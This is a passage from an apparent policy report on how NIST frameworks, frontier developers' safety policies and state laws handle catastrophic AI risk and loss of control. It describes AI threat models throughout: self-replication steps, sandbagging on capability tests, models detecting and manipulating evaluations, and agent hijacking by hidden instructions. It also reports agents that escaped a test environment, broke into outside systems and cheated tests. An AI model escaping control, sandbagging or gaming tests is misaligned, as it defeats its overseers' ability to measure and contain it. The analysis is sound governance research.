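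NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile, or as AI 600-1, came out in July 2024. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities
- confabulation, meaning false statements that a model presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
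- loss of data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenization
- human-AI configuration, such as relying too much on a chatbot or becoming attached to it
- information integrity, including disinformation campaigns
- information security, including automated hacking
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, such as untraceable data or software from suppliers

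NIST arranged its suggested actions under the framework's four functions, so a company that already used the framework could add them without starting again. Most of the twelve risks are ones that a bank or hospital might meet soon after its staff began using a chatbot. NIST also mentioned "algorithmic monocultures", its name for the problem of shared flaws, which the Berkeley researchers had raised in 2022.

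The first category on the list is weapons, which NIST's draft called "CBRN Information", according to comments from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024). The final version added "or Capabilities", which is useful because a specialised AI tool that designs a new toxin provides more than information.

NIST wrote that generative AI may make such weapons easier to obtain "in the future", but cited research in which language models gave attackers little more help than a search engine would. Making and using a biological agent would still take expertise, materials and equipment. NIST recommended monitoring whether AI tools can help plan an attack, and which data and other tools they can access.

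The research it cited tested models from around 2023, which are far weaker than today's, so the reassurance is out of date, though the advice to keep monitoring still applies. The passage also includes no estimate of how many people an attack might kill, so a company using it to fill in a risk register would have a low probability to enter but no severity.

### The evidence rule and the request for a misalignment category

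NIST limited the profile to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base". It did not consider "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems", though it might add risks in later updates. This stated exclusion is easy to see, unlike the deletion of the passage on catastrophic risk from the framework's 2022 draft.

However, NIST did not apply the rule very strictly. The weapons passage is largely about the future, and NIST conceded there that existing tools lacked some of the capabilities it described. For weapons, NIST seems to have accepted that it was enough for researchers to have studied the danger, even though they had found little of it so far.

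On June 1, 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose chief executive had once co-led IEEE's superintelligence committee, asked NIST to add "Misalignment" to the list. MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024) defines this as the risk that a system's objectives, actions or behaviour do not match human values, intentions or expectations. MIRI warned that as AI approached and surpassed human abilities, such risks could threaten even human survival. It proposed several practical steps:

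- test whether a system can plan and act by itself
- establish whether people understand what it is doing
- bring in independent auditors
- protect models against theft
- require a "positive safety case" for powerful systems, in which the developer has to show that a system is safe and not just that nobody has found a danger

NIST approved the final profile less than eight weeks later, without a misalignment category. It is unclear whether NIST considered the request and rejected it. The rule about evidence is the most likely reason for the omission, but the profile also started from a narrow set of subjects. Its public working group had concentrated on governance, tracing the origin of content, testing before release, and disclosing incidents, and NIST's suggested actions mostly address those subjects.

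The evidence rule would justify leaving out human extinction, but not misalignment as MIRI defined it. In 2016, for example, an OpenAI system playing a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. NIST could have included such failures without endorsing predictions about superintelligence. A company would then have had a reason to ask whether its own system might pursue the wrong goal.

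NIST's writers had also seen another list of AI risks that included loss of control. In a footnote, they suggested sorting their twelve risks into malfunctions, misuse and systemic risks, a scheme partly borrowed from an international scientific report that the British government had published that May. That report listed loss of control under malfunctions. NIST's malfunction category leaves it out and covers confabulation, dangerous recommendations, privacy, suppliers' components and bias.

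### Guidelines on misuse that exclude accidents

NIST had set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute to continue the work that Biden's order began. In July 2024, the institute released a first draft of AI 800-1, its guidelines on the misuse of dual-use models. A second draft followed on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order, and NIST (2025) invited comments until March 15.

Both drafts mainly address the companies that first build a model, because those companies know the most about its design and can act early. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also has short lists of tasks for others, such as cloud providers, companies that build applications, and outside evaluators. It covers weapons and cyberattacks, with an appendix on each, and sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults.

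Take the earlier example of a developer whose model might help a biologist make a dangerous virus. The framework gave its managers no method for judging the risk. Under the first draft of AI 800-1, they would have started before building the model:

1. Describe the threat: who might misuse the model, which of its abilities they would need and what they would do with it.
2. Estimate how much harm they could cause and how many people might try.
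3. Predict the new model's abilities by comparing it with similar models.
4. Set a level of risk that the company considers unacceptable.
5. Plan the security and safeguards, and be ready to change course if the risk becomes unacceptable before they are adequate.

After that, the developer would test the model, check that it had managed the risk before release, and watch for misuse afterwards. These steps are much more useful than the sentence about stopping. But the developer still sets the limit, and the institute suggested weighing benefits against risks and revising the limit if the expected benefits grew. In the second draft, developers can meet the objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate".

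The second draft also applies only to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If terrorists have a 1% chance of making a virus with existing tools, and a new model raises this to 1.5%, the marginal risk is half a percentage point. If four more developers each release a model that adds another half point, each can report the same small marginal risk, although the total chance has risen to 3.5%. Measuring marginal risk is still sensible, since holding back a model that adds no risk protects nobody. But somebody also has to track the total, and a single developer is badly placed to do that.

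The treatment of loss of control changed between the order and the two drafts.

| | Executive Order 14110, 2023 | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | In the definition of dual-use models | Among the examples of misuse | Among the examples of misuse |
| Cyberattacks | In the definition | Among the examples | Among the examples |
| Deception | Models that evade "human control or oversight" | Models that "aid deception and obfuscation" | Not among the examples |
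| Accidents | No separate mention | No explicit exclusion | Excluded in a footnote |

In the order, the danger was that a model might deceive the people supervising it. The first draft uses similar wording for an example of deliberate misuse, in which the danger is a person using the model to deceive others. The institute kept the order's full definition in both drafts. A model's ability to evade human control could therefore bring it under the guidelines, but its developer would only have to consider what malicious people might do with it.

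AI 800-1 covers misuse, so it would not apply to a model that copied itself to an outside server on its own. Some of the recommended measures would still help, such as tight security around the model and early tests of its abilities. For other risks, the institute referred developers to the framework and the Generative AI Profile, but the profile's twelve risks do not include loss of control.

It is unclear whether the institute ever finished AI 800-1. In a March 2026 overview of its work, NIST (2026) listed AI 800-2 on automated tests, AI 800-3 on statistics and AI 800-4 on monitoring after release, but not AI 800-1.

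### The Berkeley profile as a substitute

Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley do include loss of control in their profile for general-purpose models, the supplement that fits catastrophic risks into the existing steps of risk management. They published version 1.0 in 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025.

The Berkeley researchers marked some steps as the minimum for all users of their profile. For the step of setting limits on risk, they use NIST's sentence on stopping as the example. Readers can easily overlook that advice in NIST's background chapter, but a developer following the Berkeley profile has to address it when setting its risk tolerance.

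Another step is to decide who should act. Each organisation in the supply chain should take on the tasks for which it has much better information or abilities than the others. The developer would test whether a model can deceive people, since a customer could hardly do so, and the electricity company would examine which switches the system can reach.

Version 1.1 incorporates actions from the Generative AI Profile and expands on several risks that NIST's list lacks. These include sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. Both can make a dangerous model look safe, so a developer that only runs the tests and records the scores might miss the problem. Version 1.1 leaves fuller treatment of AI agents to a future version.

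There is less evidence that anyone uses the profile. The researchers tested the guidance on recent models and published the results separately, but their own tests can show only that it is workable, not that developers follow it. They also matched it to the EU AI Act and to AI companies' voluntary commitments, which should make it easier to adopt.

### The revision ordered in 2025

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, with more than 90 recommended actions, over 25 of which named NIST. One was to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. ISO had added a sentence about climate change to its management standards the year before.

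The instruction does not change the advice to stop where catastrophic risks are present, and it includes no request for NIST to expand it. NIST's website describes a revised version as "in progress", and in March 2026 it still listed the revision as future work. NIST could still drop the advice during the revision, as it dropped the passage on catastrophic risk in 2022 while rewriting the text around it. People who want to keep the advice will need to compare the versions line by line.

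In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's March overview, CAISI's five aims were to spread the use of AI in the American economy, promote American AI abroad, track competition with China, support secure deployment, and protect American AI from adversaries; they did not include preventing loss of control.

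CAISI did continue to work on some catastrophic risks. It tests models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and leads a group of federal agencies that share expertise on such tests. Agreements with frontier developers give it access to models before and after release, and let it break their usual terms of service while probing the safeguards. The framework lacks this kind of outside examination of the model itself. But the developers share results with CAISI confidentially, so the public may not learn what the tests find.

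The institute has since changed its name again, from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the president ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), a NASA page updated in November 2026, identifies this as Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026. The order is also why NIST recently listed "super intelligence" beside privacy and supply chains in its announcement on enterprise risk. In these documents the term usually just means AI, so its use doesn't show that NIST has taken up the dangers IEEE's committee wrote about.

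### NIST's work on AI agents

An AI agent can carry out a task of many steps by itself, for example by reading emails, running software and moving files. Because it doesn't wait for approval of each step, mistakes and bad intentions can do more damage than with a chatbot. Schlenoff said in a keynote that NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative began in February 2026 and that no consensus standards for agents existed yet. NIST had also asked the public about agent security and received about 400 submissions.

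Much of the work assumes that the danger comes from outside. In agent hijacking, for instance, an attacker hides instructions in a document, and an agent that reads the document obeys them. CAISI built an imitation office system with thousands of realistic files to test how easily this happens. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which focuses on agents and ways to limit the damage and is open for comment until December 18. These projects could help prevent a catastrophe that starts with a hijacked agent, but not one caused by the agent's own goals.

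NIST staff have written a series on how to identify agents and control what they may do. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second instalment. The series is useful whether an agent was hijacked or acted on its own, because in either case the electricity company can respond if it knows which agent sent a command and can withdraw that agent's permissions.

Two other pieces of work deal directly with how agents behave. CAISI published research on agents that cheat in tests to get higher scores, a mild case of a system pursuing a goal its operators did not intend. In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, handling and reporting incidents with rogue agents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). By then, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic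 had already broken into other organisations' systems, so NIST could no longer treat the whole subject as speculation about future AI.

According to gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), the practices are for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, particularly when the models are not yet on the market or have reduced safeguards. AI 800-1 had left out accidents at this stage, so the practices fill part of that gap for developers.

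NIST's next draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on November 24, returned to what people can do with AI. In it, NIST asks for comments on how to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model. Better measurements would help a developer decide whether its model makes a biological attack more likely, and would replace the old studies cited in the Generative AI Profile.

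Most companies that use the framework do not train frontier models, so the October practices are not written for them. A profile on AI in critical infrastructure would be more useful to the electricity company. NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), lists a concept note for such a profile under the framework. The profile would be a natural place to consider whether an agent connected to the grid might resist the people who run it.

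## Frontier safety policies and the laws built on them

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and twelve developers had one by the end of 2025. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish such policies.

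The policies deal with catastrophic risk directly, and those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover loss of control. But each developer sets its own limits and can change them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, whatever its competitors did, whenever its safeguards fell behind. Companies that buy AI can now read more about the dangers of the models they use, but neither state requires them to act on this information.

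### Five steps from a dangerous capability to a pause

Frontier safety policies start from what a model can do, whether or not anyone wants it to, whereas most enterprise risk frameworks start from an organisation's objectives or a system's intended purpose. A catastrophe can fall outside both the objectives and the purpose, so these enterprise frameworks can miss it.

Suppose a developer worries that a model could copy itself to outside computers and keep running there. A typical policy would take the developer through five steps:

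1. Name the capability, in this case copying itself without permission.
2. Set a threshold. The developer might choose the point at which a model can do the whole job without help, from getting out of its test environment to paying for a new server.
3. Test for it. Staff give the model each part of the job and try hard to get good results, since a half-hearted test would make the model look safer than it is. They may also set a lower alert level, such as success at half the parts, because the next version could be much better.
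4. Apply safeguards. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer tightens security, limits what the model can reach and monitors what it does.
5. Pause if the safeguards fall short. The developer stops training the model, or holds back its release, until they are good enough.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of a frontier safety policy as an "if-then" relationship between a measurement of danger, such as how much of a given job the model can do, and a measurement of protection, such as the share of escape attempts that monitors catch. The developer should be able to explain why that much protection keeps the remaining risk below the amount it has decided to accept.

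A developer that decides all this early has not yet spent heavily on the model or promised it to customers. The fifth step matters most because without it, no one has to act on a bad test result.

### From Anthropic's first policy to the Seoul commitments

According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, frontier safety policies were first proposed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic adopted one on September 19, 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with safeguards for each. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures.

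That autumn, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park. In its statement for the summit, OpenAI described the empirical understanding of catastrophic risk as "nascent" and announced a team called Preparedness to work on it. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that December. Google DeepMind published the first version of its own framework on May 17, 2024, according to its list of releases.

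Four days later, at a second summit, held in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish a policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep the risk below that level. This was the closest the industry came to a shared promise to pause, but the commitments were voluntary and each company set its own level.

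### Loss of control in three current policies

Anthropic sets out its approach in one main document, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google DeepMind does the same in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI has two. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, and keeps its older *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach to the most serious risks.

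| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | People rely heavily on the AI, and it has enough access and skill at subterfuge that sabotage could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much likelier | Three tiers of autonomy and deception; at the top, monitoring cannot rule out that the model is evading human control | The model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that it might significantly undermine human control |
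| Response | Report regularly on the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | Hold back the model unless safeguards make the risk acceptable | Reassess the risk periodically and add safeguards if it is unacceptable |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Management, on the advice of an internal safety group | "The appropriate governance function" |

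All three thresholds are hard to apply because they depend partly on a model's ability to deceive its testers, and a model that can do this might also hide that it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. To leave a margin for error, OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This is sensible, but it works only if the company is willing to act without direct evidence.

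OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines the wording of the EU's code of practice with a provision from California's law, which covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. OpenAI calls its tiers "exploratory", except those for risks from AI that improves itself.

The companies' thresholds for AI self-improvement differ widely. Anthropic's applies if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI research done by AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the second condition would not apply if progress stayed at a constant pace, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. OpenAI's highest threshold includes a fivefold acceleration that lasts for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online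 critique, argues that this is too late. Seven months at five times the usual speed would bring almost three years of progress before the threshold applied. Google DeepMind's lower threshold is AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which it does not quantify.

The responses also differ in when they apply. Google DeepMind requires risk to be acceptable before it releases a model or uses it internally in high-risk ways, but not before it develops the model further. This makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. Terrorists can't use a model until they have access to it, but a model that can use tools can cause harm during training or testing.

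Google DeepMind's policy is the least clear about who decides. Its governance section is one paragraph and names no person or committee. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, judged the new version an improvement overall but called this section thin. Anthropic's policy is the most specific. The company shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report violations anonymously, and lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, request an outside review. Without such a request, Anthropic must commission one only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

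Two reports from the summer of 2026 raised doubts about how independent the people doing this work are. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, reports that Google planned to move 90 specialists who assess the risks of its Gemini models from DeepMind to its public policy and government affairs unit. The move might give them some distance from the people who build the models, or bring them closer to the people who defend the company in public. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

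### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had already loosened its policy before 2026. In October 2024, it decided that a model's ability to replicate and adapt by itself would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards, only further tests. The same update added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to stop.

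By February 10, 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the research threshold, though it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version specified the safeguards required at each level and committed Anthropic to pause if they were not in place. In the new version, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

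Anthropic now commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have good safeguards. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous case. In other situations, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible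 for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that the old policy had clearly presented itself as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have included a condition about competitors if it had wanted one. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believed the company had broken its commitments.

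Anthropic's promise to pause was useful because it did not depend on competitors, though its new policy may well describe more accurately what it would do. Neither the Seoul commitments nor NIST's advice to cease development and deployment where catastrophic risks are present makes an exception for competitors' actions. In this respect, NIST's voluntary framework, written for any organisation, is stricter on paper than the policy of a developer that specialises in such risks.

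The other two companies also take competitors into account. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI changed its policy in April 2025 so that it might release even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind may judge a release acceptable partly because other public models are just as capable and less well protected. Each company can therefore cite the others' releases to justify its own, and the accepted level of risk can rise without anyone deciding that it should.

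### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

The first serious public test of a promise to pause development came after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In July, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached the level OpenAI defines as "critical", at which it had pledged to pause development until it had better controls.

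In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the critical level in cybersecurity.

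OpenAI also changed how it monitored its models. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough systems. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. This expense is some evidence that the company took the danger seriously.

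On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the critical level, the first of its models to do so. The company has since released Astra models to the public with stronger safeguards.

So the policy had some effect, because OpenAI did delay expensive work. But some training of Astra continued under the new security rules, and OpenAI itself decided when to resume. It was also still working out what a critical model required. When the company revised its policy in 2025, the online analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its safeguards for that level. A developer that waits to specify safeguards until a model has crossed the threshold has to design them under commercial pressure, which these policies were supposed to prevent.

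Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". In 2024, MIRI had asked NIST to require something similar for powerful systems. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company.

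### How twelve developers scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded the policies of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria they had adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group on every criterion.

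| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The largest gap is in governance. Closing it requires no scientific breakthrough, since a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor right away. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero for internal audit. Risk analysis looks harder to improve, because even a company that copied all the best practices would score only 39% on it.

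Several of the weaknesses match those of the enterprise frameworks. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it relied on words such as "severe" without tying them to a measurable condition. Most scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. Safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and companies tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of measures they would take.

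The six researchers behind these percentages all did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' policies. They scored companies against a benchmark that their own organisation had helped to write, taken from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was also one of the six. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they measured whether a commitment was present in a document, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it. But they published their reasons and quotations for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that it replaced two months later.

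Two publications from 2026 support the general finding. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, found that frontier safety policies do not fully align with international standards. Ziosi and colleagues warn that some emerging practices may even undermine established risk management. They divide the open problems into three kinds: experts may not agree on the science, frontier practice may conflict with established methods, or companies may fail to do what everyone agrees they should. Only the first kind needs more research. Their paper is not fully independent of the SaferAI evaluation, since Henry Papadatos contributed to both.

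Poor alignment with standards isn't always a fault in a frontier safety policy. A developer could follow ISO/IEC 42001 perfectly and still leave out loss of control, which these policies at least mention. The main things they lack are the older practices of stating a risk tolerance, assigning someone to challenge the decision, and checking afterwards.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

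California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought it close to California's law.

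| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
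| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The American computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would take about ten months to reach it, rather than about one.

California's law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess their safeguards, use outside evaluators and protect their models from theft. The framework must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. This improves on most of the documents written before 2023, because a large developer cannot leave out loss of control. But neither state sets a maximum level of risk or requires official approval before a release.

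Requiring developers to describe how they incorporate existing standards adds less than one might hope, because ISO 42001 and NIST's framework both leave limits on risk to the developer's own judgement. OpenAI meets the requirement by stating that these two documents and other sources inform its approach.

The law's main effect is to make developers follow what they publish. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. If a developer promises to pause "where appropriate", a court would struggle to find that it broke the promise. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep the document they use to comply with the law separate from the policy that sets out their own approach, so they can probably change that policy without changing their legal commitments.

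The fines are also small. For the $10 billion company in the earlier example, avoiding one $1 million fine would raise the value of its $50 million safety measure from at most $5 million to at most $6 million. Bad publicity might cost it much more, and publication makes a broken promise easier to notice.

### What reaches companies that buy AI

Neither law imposes duties on companies that only buy or use AI. A hospital in Los Angeles, for example, doesn't have to write a safety framework or read a developer's.

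When a large developer releases a new frontier model in California, it has to publish the model's intended uses, any restrictions on them, and a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. This gives the electricity company from the earlier example more information than it had before. The company could learn from such a report that a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, and decide to keep it off the network that controls the grid.

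The company learns much less about incidents. Developers report them to the state, which keeps the reports confidential and publishes an anonymized summary once a year. The company might therefore never find out that a model it uses had tried to evade its developer's control, unless the developer or a journalist disclosed it. Users can also report incidents to California's emergency services office, but the law doesn't require them to.

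The developers' assessments also depend on facts they may not have. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets. For now, Anthropic expects such systems mainly inside AI companies, and later perhaps in governments and other high-stakes settings. When a model runs part of a power grid, the electricity company decides how much to rely on it and what it can access. Neither state requires the company to share this information with Anthropic.

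OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that governments should require companies that host models, deployers and users, as well as developers, to secure the systems they control. The proposal is about cybersecurity, but the same controls would help against a runaway agent. OpenAI has an interest in sharing the responsibility, though its proposal still covers developers.

### The case for leaving catastrophic risk to developers

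Strong practical reasons favor giving developers most of the work. Only the developer can examine how a model was trained, test it with its safeguards removed, or change how it behaves. If 10,000 customers each spent a week every year assessing whether the same model might escape human control, most would copy their answers from the developer's report. Together they would use about 200 years of working time and learn less than one competent team at the developer.

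Customers also have no role in some of the most dangerous moments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and risk assessments at a bank or hospital would not have prevented it. Spreading the duty to assess risk among customers could do harm if a developer cited thousands of their completed assessments as proof that the risk had been checked.

These arguments are convincing for the model itself but not for what a customer connects it to. Barrett and colleagues' rule for dividing the work would still assign some of it to the electricity company, because the company knows best whether staff can run the grid by hand and how long it would take to disconnect the system.

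For most companies, the customer's share would be small, perhaps a single question about what the system controls. The electricity company would also have to ask the developer how it had tested for loss of control, who outside the company had checked the results, and how quickly it would warn customers about an incident. It would need to practise running the grid without the model, too.

An AI agent can also attack a company that has never used the agent's underlying model. A risk register that lists only the company's own AI systems would miss this danger.

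## Why the risks were left out, and whose views counted

Between 2019 and 2025, at least eight texts on AI risk left out catastrophic risk or loss of control, wholly or in part.

| Text | What it contains | How it leaves the risk out | Who objected | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, 2019 | No chapter on superintelligence, "for timing reasons" | Deferral | No known objection | None known |
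| EU expert group's guidelines, 2019 | A footnote that many members find such risks unrealistic | Deferral, through regular reassessment | Metzinger and Häggström | None to the text, but EU law now covers loss of control |
| OECD principles, 2019 | No "unreasonable safety risk" | Silence, with the judgement left to organisations | No known objection | Since 2024, people should be able to override or shut down systems |
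| European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, 2021 | Rules for specific uses of AI | Narrow definition | Future of Life Institute, later the AI Now Institute and others | The final Act and its code cover loss of control |
| NIST's framework, 2023 | Advice to stop where catastrophic risks are present | Judgement left to organisations | Future of Life Institute, Berkeley researchers and GovAI, about an earlier draft | Revision in progress |
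| ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001, 2023 | Effects on societies, but no entry for loss of control | Silence, with the judgement left to organisations | No public record | Nothing specific |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile, 2024 | Weapons and hacking, but no misalignment | Stated exclusion of "speculative risks" | MIRI | Separate advice on rogue agents in 2026 |
| AI 800-1, second draft, 2025 | Deliberate misuse | Stated exclusion of accidents | No known objection | Unclear whether anyone finished it |

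The two texts that explicitly exclude catastrophic risk are the two most recent. By 2024, governments had signed declarations about catastrophic AI risk, so drafters who left it out probably felt they had to say so. The older texts more often omit it without comment.

No single cause fits all eight rows. Five explanations are worth testing, and each works better for some texts than for others.

### Commercial interest

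The evidence of lobbying is strongest for the AI Act, where Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all tried to keep the main duties away from developers of general-purpose models. Even a voluntary framework can cost a company money. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST’s Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022), insurers or courts may expect developers to show reasonable use of NIST's guidance as part of due care. If that guidance mentioned catastrophic risk, a lawyer could then quote it against a company that had ignored it.

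There is no evidence that companies asked IEEE, the EU's expert group or NIST to remove a passage on catastrophic risk, and OpenAI asked NIST to say more about alignment. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals who signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (Goudarzi, 2023).

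Some critics suspect that the industry's backers gain from such warnings. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell objected to the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. She thought the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

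If companies can gain both from mentioning catastrophe and from omitting it, commercial interest is a weak predictor of whether a text will mention it, and a better predictor of who gets to decide what risk is acceptable. Signing a warning about extinction does a company little harm, whereas an outside limit on acceptable risk could stop a product. So commercial interest is a good explanation for the texts that leave this judgement to organisations, particularly NIST's, since trade groups asked for that, but a poor one for the removed passages.

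### Belief that the danger was unrealistic

This fits the EU's expert group best. Dignum and Floridi reportedly threatened to leave if the passage on long-term risk stayed. Floridi's motive doesn't seem to have been commercial. Klöver and Fanta mention that he had recently wanted to advise Google on its ethics board, but he had published the same view of superintelligence in 2016, well before the group existed.

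Metzinger, who wanted to keep the passage, conceded to the same reporters that the scenarios were very unlikely, but he didn't think that was a reason to ignore them. The two sides may therefore have disagreed less about how likely the scenarios were than about whether a group writing for practitioners should discuss something so improbable.

Disbelief may also explain why NIST left risks out of the Generative AI Profile, where it called them "speculative", much as Hagendorff had in his survey of guidelines. It is a less likely explanation for IEEE, which let its superintelligence committee carry on and, in the First Edition, asked governments and industry to identify decisions that people should never delegate to AI systems. IEEE would have had less reason to ask for this if it had thought loss of control absurd.

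### A preference for what people can measure and agree on

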